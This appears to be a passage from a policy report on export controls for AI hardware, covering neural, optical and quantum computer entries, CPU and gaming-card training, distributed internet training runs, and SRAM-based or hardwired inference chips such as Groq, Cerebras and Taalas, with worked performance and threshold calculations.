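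A neural computer is defined as a device designed or modified to mimic one or more neurons, "i.e." one distinguished by hardware that can change the weights and numbers of its connections "based on previous data". Spiking chips, whose units signal in pulses as neurons do, easily meet the first part of this definition. Intel's Loihi research chips can also adjust their own weights as they run, so they probably meet the second part too, although an exporter could argue that changing a weight doesn't change the number of connections. If "i.e." has its usual meaning, a device must meet the second part to qualify. That would exclude IBM's TrueNorth, which could only run networks that its users had trained elsewhere, and GPUs, which change weights through software.

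An optical computer must use light to represent data, and its "computational logic elements" must be based on "directly coupled optical devices". This wording fits a computer that works entirely with light, but it is harder to apply to a hybrid machine. Suppose a company sells a card that multiplies matrices with light, then converts the results to electrical signals so that a GPU can do the other steps. The company could argue that a part which only multiplies is not a logic element, or that the card's optical devices are not directly coupled if electronics sit between one multiplication and the next. An official could answer that light passes straight from one optical device to another within each multiplication. The entry also covers components specially designed for optical computers, but that would cover the card only if the card and the GPU together count as an optical computer.

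Exporters normally classify their own products, and the bureau doesn't generally publish its advisory opinions, so outsiders have little way of knowing how officials read these definitions.

4A004 also has newer paragraphs for machines that contain a chip above the 3A090 thresholds, which bring those machines under the AI chip rules. A related entry, 4A090, covers any computer with such a chip and explicitly includes analogue computers. But 3A090 applies only to chips with digital processing units, so 4A004 may be the only one of these entries that could apply to an optical or spiking machine without a fast digital chip.

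### Qubits and error rates

A US rule of 6 September 2024 added export controls on quantum computers, including entry 4A906, according to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a government-funded research laboratory. Quantum computers store information in qubits, such as single ions or small superconducting circuits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Operations on qubits fail far more often than operations on transistors, so a machine's value depends on its error rate as well as its number of qubits.

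The entry uses both. It measures errors in the C-NOT, an operation in which the state of one qubit determines whether a neighbouring qubit flips. These are the limits in eCFR, converted to percentages:

| Working physical qubits | Controlled if the average C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
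| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

A machine with 150 qubits and an error rate of 0.2 per cent is outside the entry, but it would come under control if its maker halved the error rate or added 50 qubits of the same quality. The stepped thresholds produce some odd results. At an error rate of 0.05 per cent, going from 99 qubits to 100 brings a machine under control, while a machine with 2,000 qubits needs a licence even if it is too noisy to be useful.

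The drafters defined their terms much more precisely than the drafters of 4A004 did. They specified what makes a qubit "connected" and "working", and noted that a quantum computer based on light may contain no qubits when switched off, because it creates them as it runs. They left out annealing machines, a more limited type that companies already sell with thousands of qubits. They also included qubit chips and control equipment specially designed for the listed machines, so a buyer cannot avoid the entry by importing a quantum computer in pieces.

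### Why quantum computers do not replace accelerators

Governments worry about quantum computers mainly because a large one could break widely used encryption. Quantum computers are a poor substitute for accelerators in training neural networks, as Sastry and colleagues also judged in 2024.

Quantum computers are slow to load data. To use a list of numbers, a quantum computer has to encode it in the state of its qubits, and for a list with no pattern this generally takes about as many operations as there are numbers. Loading a model with 35 billion weights would take tens of billions of operations. Many proposed speed-ups for machine learning assume a quantum memory that could load data almost at once, but nobody has built one at a useful scale. Getting the results out is also slow. Measuring a hundred qubits yields only a hundred ordinary bits and destroys the state, so the machine would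 have to repeat its calculation many times to produce a full set of new weights.

Quantum operations are also slow. Suppose a future quantum computer does *q* = 1 million reliable steps a second and needs only the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs, a speed-up that many proposals offer. For a task that takes an ordinary computer *N* steps, a cluster doing *S* steps a second needs *N*/*S* seconds, and the quantum computer needs √*N*/*q* seconds. The two times are equal when the task takes *S*/*q*² seconds, and the cluster is faster on any shorter task.

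For 32,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed, *S* is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹. With *q* at one million, the quantum computer breaks even only on tasks that take about a year. This estimate favours the quantum computer, which has to build each arithmetic step from many elementary operations. If each step takes a thousand operations, *q* falls to a thousand and the break-even time rises to about a million years. A larger speed-up would change this result. Quantum computers have such a speed-up for factoring large numbers, but nobody has found a comparable method for training ordinary neural networks.

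The estimate also assumes that each step is reliable. Engineers make steps reliable through error correction, which encodes one dependable qubit in many physical ones. In results published in December 2024, Google used 101 physical qubits on its Willow chip to store one corrected qubit, which still failed about once in 700 rounds of correction. A country short of accelerators would therefore gain little AI capacity from importing quantum computers of this kind.

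### Control by name and control by measure

The best argument for a named entry is that officials can write it before anyone knows what to measure. Any numerical limit they had set in the 1990s for neural or optical computers would probably have become as outdated as the line-drawing limit for graphics chips. A named entry also has no threshold for a manufacturer to design around, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20.

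But the TPU shows that a legal term can no longer match the technology it names. The TPU is a systolic array that became important to AI, yet it was outside the legal definition of a systolic array. The bureau also mentioned chips that use light or spikes in its October 2022 rule, which it would have had less need to do if 4A004 had already covered them well.

Earlier lists also named a form of AI software. The 1998 and 2001 versions controlled "expert systems", programs that apply rules written by human specialists, if they could reason about time. Expert systems were the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s, but other methods overtook them, and the August 2026 computer chapter no longer has the entry. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed a control on robots that could process three-dimensional images in real time, because the connection to military uses was too weak.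 Wassenaar members revise their list every year, so they can remove an entry that no longer serves a purpose. They may have kept 4A004 because they still value it, or only because nobody has had a strong reason to object.

Controlling computers by name, without a performance threshold, also burdens people whose machines pose no threat. A laboratory that builds a small spiking computer may need a licence to send it to a partner in China, however little the machine can do. An exception covers shipments worth up to $5,000 to some countries, a limit that has not changed since 2001. Software specially designed to develop such a computer needs a licence for more destinations than the machine does, unless an exception applies.

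Controls on technical knowledge can affect research inside the United States too. Under American rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The bureau softened this for quantum computing by leaving machines with fewer than 34 qubits out of the entry and by issuing a general licence for many researchers from China and other restricted countries. The licence lets them keep working with quantum technology in the United States, provided their employers report it each year. Berkeley Lab reminded its staff that the controls do not apply to the results of fundamental research that they intend to publish.

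Entries that set numerical thresholds can also miss relevant hardware. The 1998 and 2001 lists controlled "hybrid computers", which combine analogue and digital processing, if they had at least 32 channels for converting signals to digital form, with a resolution of 14 bits and 200,000 conversions a second. Analogue AI chips usually have many more converters, but with a resolution of 8 bits or less, so the entry would not cover most of them. The same thresholds remain on the American list, now in an entry with only anti-terrorism controls, which affect far fewer countries.

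The quantum entry is the better model for new hardware because it names a technology, exempts small machines and covers the specialised parts. The bureau could write it only because physicists already had accepted ways to count qubits and measure their errors. Optical and analogue AI hardware has no equally settled measure, but regulators could use multiply-accumulates per second at a stated precision, whatever physical process performs them. The bureau's 2022 text came close to this by treating every analogue operation as 8-bit. Restoring a similar provision to 3A090 would cover the optical card and the spiking chip more reliably than trying again to define an optical or neural computer.

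## Ordinary processors and gaming cards as AI hardware

Controls on AI chips would achieve little if developers could build advanced AI on hardware that anyone can buy. The most likely candidates are gaming cards and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer. Neither is practical for training a frontier model today, but both can run smaller models, and chipmakers keep adding AI functions to them.

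### Skipping most of a neural network

The argument for CPUs is that GPUs waste much of their computation. Each output of a neural network layer comes from one unit, or neuron, with its own weights. For a given input, many neurons produce zero or close to it, yet a GPU calculates them all. If a program could predict which neurons mattered, it could skip the rest, and a CPU might keep up with a GPU. Governments could hardly withhold CPUs, which are in millions of servers and have a large second-hand market.

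*SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) used locality-sensitive hashing to pick out the important neurons. A hash function turns a list of numbers into a short code, and a locality-sensitive one tends to give similar lists the same code. A neuron's output is large when its weights resemble the input, so the neurons worth computing are those whose weights have the same code as the input.

One way to make a code is to add and subtract the numbers in a list in a random pattern and record only whether the result is positive or negative. Suppose the input is (5, 2, 1) and the layer has three neurons. The first hash table uses two patterns, "first minus second" and "second plus third", and the second table uses "second alone" and "all three added".

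| | Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 5, 2, 1 | 2, −1, 3 | 0, 4, 1 | −3, 1, 0 |
| Code in first table | + + | + + | − + | − + |
| Code in second table | + + | − + | + + | + − |
| Full output | | 11 | 9 | −13 |

The program computes every neuron that matches the input in at least one table, so it computes A and B and skips C. Skipping C does no harm in the many networks that replace negative outputs with zero. With the first table alone, the program would have missed B. Adding tables reduces such misses, and using longer codes reduces the number of irrelevant neurons the program computes.

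For three neurons, the hashing takes more work than it saves. It saves work in layers with hundreds of thousands of neurons, such as the output layer of a shop's recommendation system, which has one neuron per product. The savings are larger in training, because the program updates only the weights between active neurons. If 5 per cent of the neurons in each layer are active, it updates 0.25 per cent of the weights.

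### What became of the method

Chen and colleagues trained a recommendation network in one hour on a 44-core CPU, compared with 3.5 hours on an Nvidia V100, then a leading data-centre GPU. *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) reported training two to seven times faster than with the original SLIDE program on the same CPUs. *Distributed SLIDE* (2022) extended the method to clusters of simple CPUs on slow networks.

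Anshumali Shrivastava, who led the research, co-founded ThirdAI to sell the method. ThirdAI announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on CPUs, at a time when the largest language models had more than a hundred times as many. *BOLT* (Meisburger, Lakshman et al., 2023) described ThirdAI's commercial software. On three recommendation datasets, a CPU roughly matched Nvidia's newer A100 in training, on a machine that cost a third to a tenth as much. But the GPU ran the finished model faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds per query compared with 4.4 for the CPU.

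ThirdAI (2023) then announced a language model with 2.5 billion weights, trained only on CPUs, and compared it with GPT-2, from 2019. AWS News' *Accelerating large-scale neural network training on CPUs with ThirdAI and AWS Graviton* (2024) summarises the company's tests on Amazon's server processors. These tests again used text classification tasks. No leading developer has adopted the method.

The results were real but applied to a narrow range of networks. Recommendation networks do most of their computation in one enormous output layer, whereas language models spread it over dozens of smaller layers. Hashing also selects different neurons for each input, so a chip that handles many inputs at once can't reuse the weights it has fetched. AI developers found a version of the idea that suits GPUs better, called "mixture of experts". Each layer contains many blocks of weights, and the model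 uses only a few of them for each token. The blocks are large enough for matrix units to process efficiently, so GPUs now benefit from skipping weights too.

### Server processors that cross the control thresholds

CPUs have become more like AI chips. Sending work from a CPU to a separate accelerator causes delays and makes programs harder to write, so designers have begun to put matrix units inside the CPU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that some of these CPUs exceeded the thresholds for export to China. Three processors from the start-up Tachyum and Tesla's D1, designed for AI training, appeared to need a full licence. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to qualify for the exception for weaker chips.

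The US Bureau of Industry and Security probably did not intend its AI chip thresholds to cover general-purpose processors, since it named these processors in a separate anti-terrorism control but left them out of its list of AI chips. The thresholds still apply to any chip that reaches them.

CPU makers rarely publish the operations per second needed to apply the rule, so exporters have to calculate the figure. A processor might have 64 cores, each with a matrix unit that, like Intel's, does 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At its normal speed of 2 billion cycles a second, it does 262 trillion operations a second and has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,100. When all its cores run at their boosted speed of 3 billion cycles a second, the TPP is about 3,150. If the chip has an area of 1,500 square millimetres, it is uncontrolled at the normal speed but falls under paragraph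 b.1 at the boosted one. CSET used the boosted speed where it could, since the rule is based on the theoretical maximum, but recommended that the bureau issue guidance.

A chipmaker could easily avoid the control by disabling the matrix units. The hypothetical chip's remaining circuits would do about an eighth as much computation, for a TPP of roughly 400. Intel disabled a feature of a 2021 desktop processor in this way, first through software and then physically.

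The thresholds also overstate what these processors can do for AI. A typical server CPU reads about 350 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it would need about 200 milliseconds to read the 35-billion-weight model in the earlier example, ten times as long as an H100. CSET knew of CPUs being used mainly to run models, not to train them. CPUs still matter to China's supply, because a company that moves inference to them can keep its scarce accelerators for training. Alibaba's cloud business has advertised Xeons for this purpose.

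Exempting CPUs would give China more computing power, but controlling them would push Chinese customers towards Chinese processors and reduce sales for American firms such as Intel, which earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China. As CPUs' matrix units improve, a fixed threshold will cover more ordinary servers, as the supercomputer limits of the 1990s came to cover office machines.

### Training over the internet

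Developers could also combine many machines in different places. Usually, each machine has a copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every training step, the machines average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. Averaging is quick inside a data centre, but over the internet it can take far longer than the training step.

Take a model with 10 billion weights and corrections of two bytes each. Every machine has to send 20 gigabytes and receive 20 gigabytes. With a connection of one gigabit a second, that takes 320 seconds. If a training step takes 23 seconds, the result depends heavily on how often the machines synchronise:

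| Steps between exchanges | Time computing | Time exchanging | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 320 seconds | 7% |
| 10 | 230 seconds | 320 seconds | 42% |
| 100 | 2,300 seconds | 320 seconds | 88% |
| 500 | 11,500 seconds | 320 seconds | 97% |

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then shares the total change in its weights. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the machines could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the copies drift apart while they train alone, so longer gaps make the average of their changes less useful, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. Using more copies also makes training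 less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power.

Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the corrections into groups of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each group, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per group instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. Each machine stored what it had not sent and added it to later corrections.

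A third method splits the model itself, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Machines with little memory can then take part, but they have to communicate constantly. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports compressing these intermediate results by a factor of 64, from 141 megabytes to 2.2.

### The largest distributed runs

The table compares distributed runs with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model with published training details according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The operation counts assume six operations per weight per token. Behemoth is a mixture of experts, so its count includes only the 288 billion weights active for each token.

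| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 17 groups of at least 8 B200s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, centralised | 2 trillion | Over 30 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ | Company data centres |

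Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the distributed runs. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. Their machines spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, compared with about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. According to the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026), it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026.

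Cruz describes Orion-100B as the largest distributed run over the open internet. It could be the largest only by number of weights, because its developers stopped it after two days to save money. But 0G, which develops a rival system, says its own framework had already scaled to 107 billion weights in 2025. Each participant in the Orion run contributed a single older GPU, and the network trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of the same GPUs in one place.

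These projects still used chips subject to export controls. A Covenant participant needed eight B200s, each far above the export thresholds, and Orion's A100s are controlled too. The projects were also much smaller than frontier training runs. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest centralised runs were about a thousand times larger than the largest distributed ones. The gap is smaller for the Anthropic models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold about 200 times Covenant's total.

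*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across its own sites in four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so one slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion weights matched conventionally trained ones, and that the system could combine two generations of TPU. The ability to mix chips could also help a developer under export controls, who might have to combine old, smuggled and domestic ones.

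### How many gaming cards equal a frontier run

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card from 2025, does about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the mode normally used for training. That is a little over a fifth of an H100's peak. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or about 150,000 RTX 5090s at the same efficiency. At their launch price of $2,000 each, the RTX 5090s would cost $300 million, much less than the H100s.

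The cards are much less attractive once memory and networking come in. Each has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to train only 2 billion weights at 16 bytes per weight. A 100-billion-weight model would have to be spread over at least 50 cards. The table adds the complications one at a time, for the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and for 10²⁶:

| Assumption added | Cards for 10²⁵ | Cards for 10²⁶ |
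|---|---|---|
| Same efficiency as H100s in a data centre | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| Each copy split over an internet connection | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Many copies that synchronise rarely | 110,000 | 1.9 million |
| Owners lend their cards eight hours a day | 330,000 | 5.8 million |

The second row assumes 25 per cent of peak speed, the share Orion achieved overall. That is generous, because Orion's machines typically uploaded at 856 megabits a second, while a home connection uploads at about 60. The third row assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of copies multiplies the computing needed by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates the same way, but from tests with only eight copies, so this row is the least certain. A run of 10²⁶ operations would also normally train a larger model, which would need more cards per copy.

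At up to 575 watts each, 1.9 million cards would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, not counting the computers around them. The 32,000 H100s, at up to 700 watts each, would draw about 22 megawatts on the same basis, roughly a fiftieth as much. Electricity for the cards would cost about $360 million over 90 days at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

People have already assembled networks of about the size needed for 10²⁵ operations. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that the rental platform Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. But protein simulations need far less communication between machines than training does, and volunteers may be less willing to help an AI developer.

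Epoch AI found that distributed training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, distributed training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that developers of distributed runs can gather enough hardware this decade. The estimate above supports that view for runs of 10²⁶ operations, but much less clearly for runs of 10²⁵.

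Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better, because machines can generate attempts at a problem without exchanging corrections at every step. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights, using four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the weights.

### Running models at home

Inference is much easier to do on consumer hardware. Rounded to 4 bits per weight, the 35-billion-weight model takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 5090. The card reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it can produce up to about 100 tokens a second for one user. A phone can run a model with 4 billion weights, which needs about 2 gigabytes at the same precision.

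Mixtures of experts help here too, since the device reads only the active weights for each token. *Raspberry Pi 5 cluster runs Qwen3-30B-A3B at 15 tokens/s on CPU* (Mendoza, 2026) describes how a company ran a model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, on four hobbyist computers the size of a bank card. Memory speed limited how fast the model ran. Nvidia now offers software that shares an AI agent's tasks among the gaming PCs and Macs in a household, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia PAIR utility joins every GPU in your home into a cluster* (2026).

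The largest open models have about a trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, they need about 500 gigabytes of memory, roughly the combined memory of sixteen RTX 5090s. A company that serves millions of users still needs data-centre accelerators. But once a developer has released a model small enough to fit on a gaming card, hardware controls cannot stop individuals from running it.

### If governments could not tell the hardware apart

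Gaming cards differ from AI accelerators partly because Nvidia deliberately limits them. It halves the speed of their matrix units in the mode normally used for training, and since 2022 it has left out the fast connector that linked some earlier cards together. Nvidia or a competitor could reverse these choices. Removing the matrix units would be harder, because games now use them to sharpen images. Export controls already apply to the fastest cards, such as the RTX 4090, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slower version of it for China.

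If the distinction between ordinary hardware and AI hardware disappeared, governments would have to choose between licensing ordinary computers and leaving AI hardware uncontrolled. Licensing would affect millions of gamers and businesses, and the second-hand market would undermine it. Technical limits on what gaming cards can do might not last. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and by 2022 users had fully bypassed the limit.

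Detection would depend on where the cards were. A warehouse with 150,000 gaming cards would draw about 90 megawatts, so it would be easier to spot than one with the equivalent H100s. Individual cards in millions of homes would be almost impossible to detect, but a project that needed so many volunteers could hardly stay secret. A company that spread its cards over dozens of small commercial sites with good network connections would be harder to detect, because no single site would stand out, and it would avoid the worst inefficiencies of home networks.

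The supply chain would remain concentrated, though less so than for accelerators. Gaming cards need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, but the best ones still depend on TSMC's factories, and their memory comes mostly from the same three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. Governments could still limit a country's supply of advanced chips, but only by limiting its supply of ordinary computers as well.

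## Digital chips that avoid high-bandwidth memory or have a model built in

Gaming cards lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they read weights more slowly. Three North American companies, Groq, Cerebras and Taalas, make chips that run language models faster than GPUs do without using HBM. Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, and Taalas builds the weights of one particular model into the silicon. All these chips are digital and much closer to large-scale use than analogue or optical hardware. They avoid the controls on memory, but they still come from advanced factories, and most exceed the American limit on speed.

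### How memory limits the speed of text

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token it writes for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights in use. Processing the user's prompt is different. The chip has the whole prompt from the start, so it can apply each weight to thousands of tokens before it fetches the next. Engineers call this stage prefill, and they call the writing stage decode. Arithmetic usually limits prefill, and memory limits decode:

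highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights used per token × bytes per weight)

An H100 running the 35-billion-weight model from the earlier example, at two bytes per weight, can generate at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, tokens a second for each user. Rounding the weights to one byte each raises the limit to about 96.

The next table applies the formula to Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights, stored at one byte each. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) gives the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU and of the Groq 3, a chip that Nvidia now sells. A Groq 3 has about 500 megabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 62 chips.

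| Hardware | Bandwidth in use (TB/s) | Limit for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 3.35 | 108 |
| One Rubin GPU | 22 | 710 |
| 62 Groq 3 chips working in turn | 150 | 4,800 |
| 62 Groq 3 chips working together | 9,300 | 300,000 |

If each chip holds a few layers of the model, the chips work in turn and only one reads at a time. If engineers split every layer across all 62 chips, the chips read at the same time but have to exchange results after each layer. The formula leaves out the time these exchanges take, so no real system comes near the last figure.

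A long conversation lowers the limit on decode speed because the chip also has to read its stored record of the text so far. Many systems raise the limit by having a small model draft several tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass through its weights.

### Groq's fixed schedule

Most processors predict which instruction will come next and keep recently used data in small memories called caches. When a prediction is wrong or the data isn't in the cache, the processor has to wait. Groq, founded by the former Google TPU engineer Jonathan Ross, left these features out of its chips. Before the model runs, software schedules what every part of every chip will do in each clock cycle, including when results pass from one chip to the next. The model's weights stay spread across the SRAM of many chips.

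GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip, which has 230 megabytes of SRAM, on a 14-nanometre process. In early 2024 Groq was using 576 of these chips to run one model with 70 billion weights. Samsung makes the Groq 3 on a 4-nanometre process. A full rack of 256 Groq 3 chips has 128 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the rack at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, with 100,000 tokens of text already in the conversation. The fastest public service reached 870, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The comparison favors the Groq 3, which was handling one request at a time on a private system while its rivals were serving the public. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model. That exceeds the limit for chips working in turn, so the system was probably splitting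 layers between chips, drafting tokens in advance or both.

Groq gave up memory capacity for this speed. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need about 2,000 Groq 3 chips but only four Rubin GPUs. Nvidia has published no independent measurement at that size.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 without buying the company. Groq announced that the licence was non-exclusive and that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff would join Nvidia, while Groq continued as an independent cloud business. Most reports put the price at $20 billion. Former Groq engineers are suing the board, alleging that it kept billions from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). Groq plans to install Nvidia's version of the chip. The cloud company Nebius will be the first to offer it (StorageReview, *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters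 Full Production*).

### Cerebras's whole wafer

A chip factory normally prints dozens of processors on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Cerebras leaves most of the wafer in one piece and adds wiring across the lines where the wafer would normally be cut. TSMC makes its current processor, the WSE-3, on a 5-nanometre process. The WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of memory (Willison, 2024). A chip this large always has flaws, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around the broken ones.

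At the launch, Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and 450 on the 70-billion-weight version. Willison got 1,833 from the public demonstration. Cerebras gives the memory's bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, that would allow about 1.3 million tokens a second on the small model, so memory bandwidth no longer limits the machine's speed. The machine probably spends most of its time working through the layers in order and moving results between cores.

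The WSE-3 can also train models, unlike most chips designed for fast inference. For models too large for the wafer, Cerebras keeps the weights in a separate memory cabinet and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. For fast inference, the weights have to fit in SRAM, so the 70-billion-weight model takes four wafers at two bytes per weight. Each wafer needs its own liquid-cooled machine, which draws about 23 kilowatts.

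Cerebras is now listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and it has announced a joint inference product with the chip designer AMD.

### Taalas's built-in model

A factory builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above, printing each layer through a patterned plate called a mask. Taalas stores a model's weights in mask ROM, an old type of permanent memory whose contents are set by the wiring pattern. To make chips for a different model, Taalas changes only two metal layers, so a factory can have new cards ready in about two months, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

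TSMC makes Taalas's first chip, the HC1, on a 6-nanometre process. It has Llama 3.1 8B built in, plus some SRAM for the conversation. Taalas measured it at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, roughly nine times Cerebras's speed on the same model. The card draws about 200 watts. Taalas says that one transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it, but the company keeps the method secret. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it.

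The HC1 gives up some quality for some of its speed. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic acknowledges that the chip's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights makes its answers worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Taalas promised standard 4-bit weights in its second generation, with up to 20 billion weights per chip, and a frontier model by this winter. The Next Platform guessed that DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion weights, would take about 35 cards. The 17,000-token measurement is for a small model from 2024, and the larger models were still only planned.

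AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026, according to a German investor site (*AMD-Aktie*, 2026). AMD has not published the price, but *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) puts it at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs but has not said when. Groq's engineers are now at Nvidia, so two of the three designs belong to the companies that already sell most of the world's GPUs, and governments have fewer new firms to watch.

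### Different machines for training and inference

Nvidia sells the Groq 3 for use with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs do the prefill, and the Groq chips generate the answer. OpenAI has also designed an inference processor, Jalapeño, with Broadcom in nine months, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). Companies now run models on such a scale that a chip used only for inference can pay for itself.

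A regulator who added up the peak speeds of Groq 3 chips would greatly overestimate how large a model their owner could train. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips equals about 159 H100s by peak 8-bit speed, the measure Epoch AI uses. But the usual training method needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the rack's 128 gigabytes would hold a model of at most 8 billion weights, even before leaving room for intermediate results. Training a 100-billion-weight model would take the memory of 3,200 Groq 3 chips or 20 H100s.

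Inference chips can still contribute to training by generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning. An attempt 100,000 tokens long takes 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and about 30 seconds at 3,400. Groq and Cerebras machines can load the improved weights after each round, but a Taalas chip has its model built in, so its attempts would soon come from an outdated model.

It could still produce training text for other models. At 17,000 tokens a second, one card generates nearly 1.5 billion tokens a day, and a thousand cards would generate nearly 1.5 trillion. Text from an 8-billion-weight model has limited value, but text from a frontier model would be more valuable.

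### What the export rules count

All these chips escape the limits on HBM exports, because they contain none. They don't escape the limit on total processing performance (TPP), which depends only on arithmetic. Groq's first chip has four grids of 320 by 320 multiply-accumulate units and runs at 900 million cycles a second:

4 × 320 × 320 × 900 million = 369 trillion multiply-accumulates a second

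TPP = 2 × 369 × 8 ≈ 5,900

That is above the licence threshold of 4,800 and higher than the score of Nvidia's A100, which was made on a newer process. The Groq 3 does 1,230 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 9,840. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the WSE-3, but that figure counts operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. If the rate without the skipped operations is an eighth as high, the TPP is still 250,000.

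The HC1 is harder to classify because Taalas has not published its peak speed. Generating 17,000 tokens a second with 8 billion weights takes 136 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. With 8-bit inputs, that gives a TPP of about 2,200 and a performance density of 2.7, and the rule does not cover a chip with those figures. With 16-bit inputs, both figures double, and paragraph b covers the chip as one of the weaker data-centre chips. If the HC1 can serve several users at once, its peak speed is higher still and it could need a full licence.

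Limits on memory bandwidth work poorly for these chips. The January 2026 policy of reviewing some licences for China case by case limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second, but the Bureau of Industry and Security counts only bandwidth to DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM stacks and gaming cards. It therefore doesn't count the 150,000 gigabytes a second at which the Groq 3 reads its SRAM. The rule's summary also restricts the policy to chips on sale in the United States when the rule was published, which would exclude the Groq 3, but the conditions in the regulation itself don't include this restriction.

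Counting all SRAM bandwidth would be a poor remedy because ordinary GPUs also have very fast SRAM, though too little to hold a large model. Officials could instead measure how quickly a full system can read every weight of a standard model. The same measure would then apply to a rack of Groq chips and a server of GPUs.

This confusion has already appeared in news coverage. In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia would ship Groq 3 chips to China by the end of the year, with the silicon unchanged because it already complied with American rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* (2026) suggested that a chip with no HBM could be exported under the thresholds. But the Groq 3's TPP of 9,840 means it needs a licence, so The Information's report can be right only if Nvidia expected to get one. Nvidia said it had no such sales in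 China and no version planned for that market.

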